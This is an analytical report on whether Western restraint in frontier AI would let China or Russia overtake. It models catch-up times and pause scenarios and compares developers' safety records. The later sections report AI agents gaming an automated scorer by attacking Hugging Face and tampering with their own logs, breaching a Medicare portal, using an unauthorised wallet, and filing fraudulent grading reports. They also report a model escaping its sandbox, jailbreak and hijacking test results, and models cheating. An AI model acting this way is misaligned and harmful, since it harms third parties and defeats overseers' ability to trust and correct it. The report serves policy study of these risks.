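Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April 2026 that China was running its own races to make models more efficient, get more people using them, and build AI into robots, cars and other machines. In August 2025, China's State Council set out the "AI Plus" programme, which targets adoption rates for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet those targets even if its models always stayed six months behind.

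Spending also suggests that Beijing is not trying to reach superintelligence first at any cost. Chan testified that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. Beijing could do more to make up the difference, and one of its largest new commitments, a $138 billion venture capital fund, has robotics as a key target.

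Chips are the exception. Chan compared China's effort to build its own chip industry to the Manhattan Project, and the latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome export controls. Chinese manufacturers want to increase production of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. China needs those chips to use AI widely, but they would also let it compete for the frontier later. Chan attributes China's present priorities partly to a lack of compute and capital, so they may change when that shortage ends.

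The heads of China's AI labs have stated more ambitious goals than the government has in its published policies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that China could not remain a follower forever. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a step towards superintelligence.

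Beijing has not ordered an AI race, but that is weak evidence that there isn't one, because Washington did not order OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence either. A race needs only companies that want to win and a government that lets them try. Beijing could, however, stop its labs more easily than Washington could stop American ones.

#### Xi's speech in Shanghai

At the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, called AI a "rare, historic opportunity" and said he wanted it to gallop "with both speed and stability" (Xi 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, published text). He also said that AI must stay "always under human control" and that governments should refine their measures to "forestall loss of control", but he did not commit China to slowing down.

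DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* gives specialists' differing views on how much to infer from this. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote that it was Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically, but she thought it unclear whether China's leaders share Western researchers' worries about AI that pursues the wrong goals. "Control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected stricter testing before release, together with vigorous competition.

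Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another consultancy, attributed the change to the progress of Chinese models. When they were further behind, officials regulated how people used them and treated the safety of the models themselves as a distant problem. As the models approach the frontier, China faces that problem itself. Lu was unsure whether the new attitude was sincere or opportunistic. If it is sincere, China might become more cautious as it catches up, much as the follower does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

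Xi also said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) quotes George Chen of The Asia Group, who took the speech to mean that China would not let America monopolise AI. To prevent a monopoly, China has to stay close behind America but does not have to overtake it.

#### Keeping Chinese models at home

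Beijing increasingly treats its best AI as something to protect. The Decoder reported that in 2026 the Ministry of Commerce met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on foreign access to top models, including unreleased ones. In May, an expert panel had suggested requiring only registration for basic open-source tools but a security review for advanced technologies. The most sensitive models would stay unpublished or be available only in China.

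On 16 October, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The rules would cover running restricted models on servers abroad but exempt foreigners who use them over the internet (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Officials called the restrictions necessary and cited concerns about "misuse and abuse" (Chan Ho-Him, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, 2026). Less than a week later, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026).

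The draft rules suggest that Beijing thinks it has technology worth guarding, as a country that expects to compete at the frontier would. But the quick registrations suggest that it wants foreigners to build on Chinese models. The rules don't address how fast Chinese labs may develop AI, so they are better evidence that Beijing can control its labs than that it plans for them to overtake American labs.

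### What Russia is trying to do

In September 2017, President Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He added that he would not want anyone to have a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead.

Russia's official strategy is far more modest, and its computing target is too low for a government that means to overtake the United States. Putin approved the strategy in 2019 and revised it in February 2024. It now aims to raise the total power of Russia's supercomputers from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second) by 2030. By the measure normally used to rank supercomputers, that is roughly what 15,000 to 25,000 H100s can do, or about 1% of what China already had at the end of 2025.

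Putin's later statements have been more about independence than victory. In November 2023 he called a Western monopoly in AI unacceptable and dangerous, and complained that Western models ignored Russian culture. At the start of 2025 he told his government and Sber to work with China on AI. Ng and Chan report that Russia was also among 29 countries that signed an agreement with China to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

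Russia is therefore the state in the table that cannot win but still gains from taking part. It wants AI for its army and its economy, and does not want to depend on Western companies. Western restraint would not change that, so the premise is true of Russia, but this gives the objection little support. Russia may also end up depending on China instead. Yandex and T-Bank have built models on Alibaba's Qwen, and China's proposed export controls could give Beijing a say in whether they can do so again.

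### Whether Western restraint would calm a rival

China might want to keep up partly because it fears what the United States would do with a large lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could reduce that fear. By "restraint" they mean a believable promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, rather than a slowdown. They mainly want to prevent war, but they note that frightened governments might also develop AI more recklessly to keep pace.

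Such a promise is hard to believe because AI could make the United States so powerful that it no longer had to fear the consequences of breaking its word. American intentions could also change, through an election or the temptations of power. Spending a lot of money to prove good faith would not help much, because a government that planned to dominate others would gladly spend as much to avoid being attacked first.

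Patell and Guest think it more promising for the United States to hand over assets that it would lose if it broke its word. Washington could also have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave, but foreign governments would find it hard to check that the models complied or that no secret model existed. China is probably uncertain whether the United States is about to gain overwhelming power and whether it would abuse that power, so several imperfect measures together might be enough to keep China from doing anything drastic. Reassurance would be very difficult if China were certain of both.

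A slowdown could be more convincing than a promise. An aggressive United States would lose more by slowing down than a peaceful one would, because it would be delaying the power it wanted. But China would have to see that the slowdown was real and applied to every leading lab. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Those analysts might not be reassured if one company paused while others continued, or if Washington tightened chip controls at the same time.

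A slowdown would also give China a better chance of overtaking, which could outweigh the reassurance. Suppose second place is worth 20 to a follower, as in the table, and 15 of that is insurance against American domination. If a slowdown reduces the insurance value to 5, second place is worth 10. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 15, the follower will continue if its chance of overtaking is above 5%. Russia's chance would probably stay below that, but China's could easily rise above it if American labs stopped for long.

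Washington could keep China's chance of overtaking low by making the slowdown conditional. American labs would hold back unless Chinese labs passed them, in which case they would return to full speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, finds that this kind of threat can sustain pacing when the risk is in the middle range, provided both sides do better by pacing than by racing. The United States has several times China's compute, so the threat would be credible.

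The threat would work only if Washington found out in time. When Fudenberg and Koh assumed that firms could see each other's models only after a delay, pacing in that middle range broke down if the delay was too long, because a firm could build too large a lead before its rival responded. Chinese labs now publish most of their leading models, which makes their progress fairly easy to follow. If Beijing adopted the expert panel's idea of keeping its most sensitive models at home, Washington would have more trouble telling whether China had stopped at the American level or passed it.

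## How long a leader could slow down before being overtaken

If American labs stopped improving their models while Chinese labs carried on, the Chinese labs would probably catch up in seven months to a year. Nobody has measured this, because no leading country has ever stopped. The estimate comes from putting what is known about China into a model from the first half of *Agreements Have a Clock*, where Gan works out what a leader can do without an agreement.

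### Why catching up takes longer than the lag

Gan divides a follower's progress into diffusion and the follower's own research. In the simplest version, research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, while diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the gap with the leader. Diffusion therefore adds less as the follower catches up, because there is less left to copy.

This example uses the imaginary labs A and B again, and A stops advancing when it has 160 points and B has 100. Both had been gaining 10 points a month, so B is six months behind. This time B gets only 2 of its 10 monthly points from its own research and the other 8 from diffusion, which closes 13.3% of the gap each month.

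| Months after A stops | Gap in points | B's monthly progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 35 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 19 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 8 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 0 | 2.0 |

B covers 41 points in the first six months and only 19 in the next six, because by then it has little left to copy.

In general, the catch-up time depends on the progress *a* that the follower makes each month through its own research, the fraction *δ* of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and the gap *G* when the leader stops. The gap at first shrinks by *a* + *δG* a month, but diffusion contributes less as the gap narrows. The catch-up time is ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*, where *u* = *δG*/*a* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. For B, *u* is 8/2 = 4, so the catch-up time is ln(5)/0.133, or about 12 months.

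If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, its lag was the gap divided by its speed, *G*/(*a* + *δG*). The ratio of the catch-up time to this lag is (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*, which is 1 if the follower copies nothing and rises the more it copies.

Gan uses the formula in reverse, starting from two judgments in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The group thinks the United States is four to eight months ahead, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs halted. Together these determine how much of China's progress comes from diffusion:

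| Lag | Catch-up time | Progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 94% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 80% |
| 8 months | 12 months | 58% |

Gan's main scenario also accounts for growing compute and for better AI speeding up research, but its figure for a six-month lag is almost the same, at 81%. That figure is only as reliable as the one-year estimate. The AI Futures Project bases that estimate on Chinese labs distilling American models and using American algorithms, but doesn't show how this leads to 12 months.

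scaling01 estimated in July that Chinese labs would match Claude Mythos Preview about 9 to 11 months after its release. This looks like independent support, but it extends trends from a period when American labs were still advancing. It can't show how fast Chinese labs would go with nothing new to copy.

### How much China borrows

If China borrows less than Gan assumes, its own research must be faster, since it has kept pace. It would then catch up sooner after an American halt. Gan calculated this for a follower that stays six months behind:

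| Follower's own research speed, compared with the leader's at the same capability | Progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (main scenario) | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 71% | None | 6.0 months |
| 100% (equal compute) | None | 4.4 months |

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a 2026 blog post from inside the AI company Zyphra, gives a reason to doubt the top row. It argues that copied answers mostly give a model a start on reasoning, and that the large gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that a lab could skip the copied answers altogether, though less efficiently. But distillation is only one of the ways AI advances spread between labs.

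The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, thinks the American lead might be far longer than seven months if Chinese labs did not train their models on the outputs of American ones. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, it infers from the steadiness of China's lag that Chinese labs use this technique, called distillation, on each new American model and release their own a few months later.

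A steady lag is weak evidence of copying, because if a follower's compute grew as fast as the leader's, it would stay the same distance behind even if it copied nothing. The size of the lag is more informative. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. On that assumption, a country with between a fifth and a fourteenth of America's compute would be 14 to 23 months behind if it relied on its own research and used its compute as well as America does. China is about six months behind, so it must be copying a good deal, using its compute better, or both.

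Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up. They could invent better methods, but the richer labs can run more experiments and pay more for talent. They could also reproduce other labs' methods, but the richer labs can do the same. In seven months, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, helps the poorer labs most. Epoch AI guesses that it cuts the compute they need several-fold, but calls the evidence patchy. It doubts that the three approaches together make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

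Another way to check Gan's figure of 81% is to compare it with China's compute. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so doing research at 13% of the leader's speed corresponds to having only 1.7% of the leader's compute. China has between 7% and 20% of America's compute, which under the same assumption corresponds to 27% to 45% of America's research speed. The catch-up time is then roughly seven to nine months instead of 12.

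That calculation uses national totals, and the difference between individual labs can be larger. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. It is therefore still plausible that a leader could slow down for a year before being overtaken, though much less so if China obtained as many chips as the United States.

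The last part of the catch-up could also be harder than Gan's smooth curve suggests. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that progress at the frontier comes mainly from more training compute, while better methods matter most for reproducing weaker models with less compute. The compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period the paper covers. A Chinese lab might therefore quickly get close to an American lab that had stopped, then need many more chips to match it.

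### Slowing down without stopping

In the simple version of Gan's model, a leader can slow down and still stay ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research.

If A slows from 10 points a month to 2, B keeps getting closer but never passes it. At 1 point a month, B passes A after about 16 months. At 4 points a month, the gap settles at 15 points and A keeps its lead indefinitely. But B would need only five months to close that gap if A stopped, so A would have lost most of its time to respond to a surprise.

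In the main scenario, this threshold means that when the two are equally capable, the leader stays ahead if it puts at least as much compute into capability research as the follower effectively does. A racing leader uses half its compute for this, but the follower in Gan's model is so weak on its own that 0.86% of the leader's compute would be enough. If the follower has between a fourteenth and a fifth of the leader's compute and also uses half of it for capability research, the leader needs to use 3.6% to 10% of its own. American labs could therefore cut the compute they use for capability research by 80% or more without China passing them, provided China doesn't use its chips much better than they do.

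The threshold rules out the slowest proposals, such as the common research share of 0.06% that Gan found best for labs with no foreign competitors. In the main scenario, which includes a Chinese follower, that share would let China overtake the labs in less than 14 months.

### What one country's pause could achieve

The same model estimates the chance of catastrophe while AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists. The table shows that chance for the whole world under different policies by the leader, with the follower racing regardless. The middle column assumes the danger ends once either country reaches the final level. The last column assumes the other country continues until it gets there too.

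| Leader's policy | Danger ends with the first arrival | Both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with research compute moved to safety | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, with all compute serving customers | 71% | 96% |
| 5% of compute on capability research, 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| 0.85% on capability research, 25% on safety | 67% | 67% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
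| Only older models allowed in AI research | 87% | 97% |

A 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the risk from 80% to 29%, close to the 27% Gan finds if both countries pause for a year. Pausing alone works nearly as well, even though the follower keeps racing, because the pause starts when only the leader's AI has reached the level at which risk begins in the model. The follower spends the year reaching that level and is assumed to pose no risk until it does. Meanwhile, the leader accumulates safety knowledge and quadruples its compute, so it pulls ahead again when it resumes.

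A mutual pause can last longer than a pause by the leader alone. A leader acting alone has to resume after 12 months or lose its lead, because the follower has caught up by then. If both countries pause for 24 months, the risk falls to 7%.

A pause also achieves little if nobody uses it for safety research. If companies spend the year only serving customers, the risk is still 71%. The simplest rule the AI Futures Project suggests would limit companies to serving customers, though the group regards it as a stopgap until the government has rules that would let labs resume training.

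The 29% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the danger ends once the first developer succeeds. For that to happen, the leader would have to use its AI to stop the follower's programme or protect everyone from it, which is the sort of power rivals fear. If the follower instead completes its own programme, the pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. If the follower also adopts half of the leader's safety findings, the risk with a pause is 47%. An American lab that paused would therefore have good reason to publish what it learned about safety, even if it kept its other methods secret.

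These results also depend on the inputs. The 80% risk from a race assumes that the leader alone poses a 75% risk, an example taken from the AI Futures Project. If the leader alone poses a 25% risk, the risk from a race is 28%, so a pause can reduce it by much less. If progress between the two levels takes 36 months instead of 18, a pause by one country lowers the risk from 87% to 49% at best, and the leader should wait about 15 months before starting it.

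### Rules that slow the leader too late

Two of the policies in the table make the world less safe than an unrestricted race, although both reduce the danger from the leader's own AI. One sets a ceiling on monthly risk, and regulators slow a lab whenever its work becomes too dangerous. This lowers the risk posed by the leader alone from 75% to 65%. The other lets labs use only older models for AI research, which lowers that risk to 68%.

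Both rules have most of their effect late, when AI is most capable and most dangerous. The follower then nearly catches up, so two countries have very dangerous systems, and Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. Under the ceiling, the follower's contribution to catastrophe risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47. Fixed limits on research compute spread the delay more evenly and avoid much of this.

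The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late, mainly because more capable AIs could do better safety research. Gan leaves this benefit out by assuming that a month of safety research is equally productive at every level of capability. The AI Futures Project's best guess at the ideal system is a well-run risk ceiling, and it suggests that labs might have to use models at least nine months old for AI research. Gan's ceiling stays fixed however close the follower gets, while the AI Futures Project would relax its own if China sped up.

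Gan's result is therefore a good argument against a rigid ceiling when a rival is close, but not against every ceiling. The AI Futures Project partly accepts this, noting that early delay may be better if competitors can easily steal or distil the leader's models.

### How a leader could gain more time

Chip controls slow the follower's own research, while better security reduces diffusion. Halving the rate of diffusion in Gan's main scenario lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months. Since research speed grows with the square root of compute, chip controls would have to cut the follower's effective research compute by about 44% to slow its research that much.

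These gains are small compared with Amodei's "extra year or two". How they compare with each other depends on how much of its progress China borrows. With a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, a 10% cut in either China's own research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months. If the catch-up time is only eight months, the cut in research still adds 0.6 months, but the cut in diffusion adds only 0.2. So people who think distillation matters little have more reason to rely on chip controls.

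Gan treats diffusion as a steady flow, which leaves out the possibility that a spy could steal a finished AI model and close the gap in a day. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks that slowing down while improving security could produce a longer lead than racing.

### If the lag were years

People who object to Western restraint often describe China and Russia as years behind. In the simple model, a follower that has been keeping pace needs at least as long as its lag to catch a leader that stops, so a rival two years behind would need at least two years.

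A rival with enough chips could do it faster. The next table applies one of Gan's formulas to a follower that copies nothing, with compute in both countries doubling every six months.

| Lag | Catch-up time with the leader's compute | With a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 11.3 months |
| 12 months | 7.0 months | 16.4 months |
| 24 months | 9.7 months | 21.0 months |

Copying would shorten all these times. Anthropic thinks America could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. That lead would allow a pause of a year or more if China still had about a tenth of America's compute, but not if China had caught up in chips.

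Russia has perhaps a two-thousandth of America's compute. Even if it were only a year behind and doubled its compute every six months, it would need about four and a half years to catch up through its own research. It could get there sooner by running Chinese models, but only once China had caught up and published them. China would therefore force an American pause to end long before Russia could.

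## Whether it matters who builds the system

If a Chinese lab overtook the Americans during a slowdown, the world would be less safe only if it mattered which of them got there first. The objection's fourth premise is that it does matter, because Western developers would build a more controllable system. People who say this usually have three claims in mind:

1. Western developers are technically better at keeping AI under control.
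2. Western institutions catch failures and correct them.
3. A controlled system would serve better ends in a democracy's hands.

The evidence that Western developers are more skilled mostly concerns preventing customers from misusing a model, which is different from keeping the model itself under control. Western institutions have exposed more failures, though often late. The case for preferring that a democracy build the system is stronger, but it doesn't depend on whether the system can be controlled, since a perfectly obedient system could still help a government repress people. The main tests and rankings leave out Russian developers, so they can only compare Western labs with Chinese ones.

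### Stopping people from misusing a model

A jailbreak is a trick for getting a model to comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes tests that CAISI published in September 2025. The tests covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. When jailbroken, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Anthropic's comparison uses these figures.

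DeepSeek's model did what the user asked, probably because DeepSeek had put less work into training it to refuse. That is a good reason to worry about criminals using the model, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek had lost control of it.

Another CAISI test is more directly relevant to control. It gave AI agents a task, then exposed them to malicious instructions meant to divert them from it. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents based on the best American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The user of a hijacked agent has lost control of it, although another person has gained that control.

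These results cover one Chinese company's models from 2025. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, it reported only on capability and cost. The US government also had an interest in the outcome. Its commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the 2025 results as proof that "American AI dominates". In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But the testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do, so the test can't show whose safeguards were better.

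Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, tests models from both countries. In 2025 it tried 31 jailbreaks on models from 15 developers and scored how well each model resisted. Only 40% of the models scored above 80, and only OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models did so consistently. Google's models, which are also Western, did not, so the results are better evidence that two companies are good at this than that Western developers are in general.

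Strict refusals can also drive legitimate users to Chinese models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) says that Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 while dealing with the July break-in, after an American model refused its requests for help with cyber defence.

### Keeping control of the system itself

Misuse tests measure how a model responds when someone asks it to do harm, but loss of control can happen without such a request. There is much less evidence comparing countries on loss of control than on misuse, and it doesn't clearly favour either side. Britain's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that every model it tested sometimes cheated to achieve an objective. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) concludes that knowing who built a model does little to help a government decide how to regulate it.

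Concordia also calculates an index of loss-of-control risk, which combines a model's dangerous abilities with its safety scores. In 2025 the index was low for GPT and Claude models and rose sharply for Grok, from the American company xAI. Concordia gives some weight to honesty, because a model that misreports its abilities or intentions is harder to control. Only four models scored above 80 on its honesty test, and 30% of the models tested scored below 50. In May 2026 Concordia's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

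The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, does similar work. It sets "red lines" for outcomes that nobody should accept and "yellow lines" as early warnings. A model below the yellow line is fit for routine use with monitoring, while one above it needs stronger safeguards. In the first round of tests, in July 2025, no Chinese or American model crossed a red line, though some reasoning models crossed yellow lines for deception or for copying themselves. The laboratory updated the assessment in February 2026 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*). Chinese researchers are therefore studying loss of control, although Chinese companies may not act on their findings.

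Such tests can also miss a lot. Concordia gave GPT models some of its lowest risk scores in 2025, but the next summer OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

### OpenAI's record in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI had given its agents cybersecurity problems, some of which may have been impossible to solve. The research groups METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, found that 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

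METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they could already produce without solving the problems properly. Early accounts had suggested that the agents were trying to steal the answers. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the agents also tampered with the records of their own actions.

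OpenAI didn't know at first that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence that its agents were behind it on 20 July and admitted responsibility a day later. The agents had been running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its public products.

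In June another OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It gained access to both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September that the agent was not thought to have reached any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He also said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

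By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), most dated from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. One model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. Another paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers hadn't given it. In both cases, the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether its actions were ethical, but it went ahead. In the most recent case, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports.

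The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks training may have encouraged this behaviour. If a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the model anyway, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. Chinese labs also use reinforcement learning, so they face the same problem. One of Concordia's October briefings covers DeepSeek's efforts to reduce it.

OpenAI says it has since blocked live internet access during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring. But monitoring may be getting harder. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning revealed much less about possible misbehaviour than before.

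This record rules out the idea that leading Western developers can reliably control their systems. It doesn't show that Chinese developers do any better.

### Why open developers look worse

The public record of AI incidents is biased against labs that disclose them. A lab that has 20 incidents and publishes 19 looks worse than a lab that has 100 and publishes none. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 cases that public documents described in enough detail to include. Anthropic had published 21 of them in the reports that accompany its new models, and OpenAI had published the other three. The absence of cases from Google, xAI and Chinese labs does not mean they had none.

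Outside testing gives a fairer comparison, and it has found problems with at least one Chinese model. During cybersecurity tests in Britain, Moonshot's Kimi K3 used a configuration flaw to get out of its test environment and onto the internet. It did no direct harm, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an automated summary of press reports. The public learned of the escape from a company called Frontier Security. Outsiders can test a model once Moonshot has released it, but they can't see what happened during training.

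OpenAI hasn't always been forthcoming either. Its agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, starting in mid-May. OpenAI knew for weeks and chose not to disclose it, later explaining that the incident was similar to ones it had already shared. It commented only after outside researchers published the evidence (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

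### Institutions that catch failures

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of developers' safety practices. Seven experts, one of them based in Beijing, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence from before 3 June. Scores run from 0 to 4.3. "Existential safety" covers companies' plans for keeping highly advanced AI under control.

| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety |
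|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US and UK | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.AI | China | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F |

If Google DeepMind is counted as American, the US companies average 1.78 and the Chinese companies 0.74. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is nearly twice the gap between those averages, and Mistral scores lower than any Chinese company. Someone who prefers careful developers would therefore favour three particular companies rather than Western companies in general, and even those three scored badly on existential safety.

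The index partly measures openness, because it relies on public documents and a survey that only one Chinese company, Z.AI, answered. A secretive company could therefore be safer than its grade suggests. The evidence also predates the Hugging Face attack, which might have changed OpenAI's grade.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped theirs. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that voluntary safety commitments were eroding before governments had put anything durable in their place.

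Western institutions helped expose OpenAI's failures. Hugging Face was free to publish what had happened to it, journalists and outside researchers kept investigating, and an allied prime minister publicly criticised the company. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts, and they published a 91-page analysis. But much of this depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that no American transparency law passed so far would cover such incidents. The White House accord adds audits but no penalties.

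China's system gives outsiders fewer safeguards to rely on. Graylin, who met representatives of Chinese labs at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, found that the labs generally treat safety as compliance with rules, and that regulators mainly care about controlling information. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory can demand access to other developers' models before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve them. None of the Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul had fulfilled them, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, although compliance was patchy elsewhere too.

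Several Chinese developers told Graylin that American chip controls make safety worse, because labs with little compute are more likely to cut corners. They have an interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible because testing takes compute. Part of any Chinese shortfall in safety may therefore come from Western policy.

Chinese attitudes are changing:

- **Late 2025.** A major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon (*AI Safety in China #24*).
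- **February 2026.** A government think tank that tests AI added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark (*AI Safety in China #26*).
- **September 2026.** China's AI regulator itself drew attention to loss of control, according to Concordia.

Beijing could order its labs to take this danger seriously, but labs and officials might not admit to a failure that embarrassed the government. Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths on tainted meat, and Moscow didn't acknowledge the military's responsibility until 1992.

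### Once anyone can run the model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, fix its flaws and switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It gives up all three abilities if it publishes the model's parameters. Other people can then train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests, give it tools the developer would never have allowed, and run it where nobody is monitoring it. The developer may never find out if the model misbehaves.

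Publishing a model's weights also has advantages. Outsiders can study the model, and Hugging Face could use an open-weight model in its own defence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) accepts that openness can support transparency and innovation, but warns that openness makes it harder to control how people modify and use a model.

The fourth premise has some support here, because Chinese labs publish most of their leading models and American labs publish few of theirs. But this difference comes from a business strategy that could change, and OpenAI has published gpt-oss. Tech Policy Press infers that Chinese officials did not regard the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Beijing may introduce rules that vary with a model's risk, so officials may treat more powerful models differently.

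Russia can use the models that Chinese developers publish, so their decision to publish matters more for Russia than the skill of its own developers. Safer development in China would help only if its effects lasted through any changes Russian users made to the models.

### What a controlled system would be used for

Some people who fear Chinese AI worry that it would obey its owners. CNAS (2026) writes that the Chinese Communist Party treats advanced AI as essential to political control as well as to its military and economic ambitions. An obedient system could read everyone's messages, identify dissidents and direct police robots that never refuse orders.

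CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models. China's 2023 rules require AI services to follow the party's values, so this is a sign that DeepSeek made its models behave as the government wanted. Better control would make such a system more useful for repression. Someone who fears a permanent Chinese dictatorship must therefore assume that Chinese AI can be controlled, while the fourth premise is true only if Chinese AI is less controllable than Western AI. Both dangers could be real, but the same system couldn't pose both at once.

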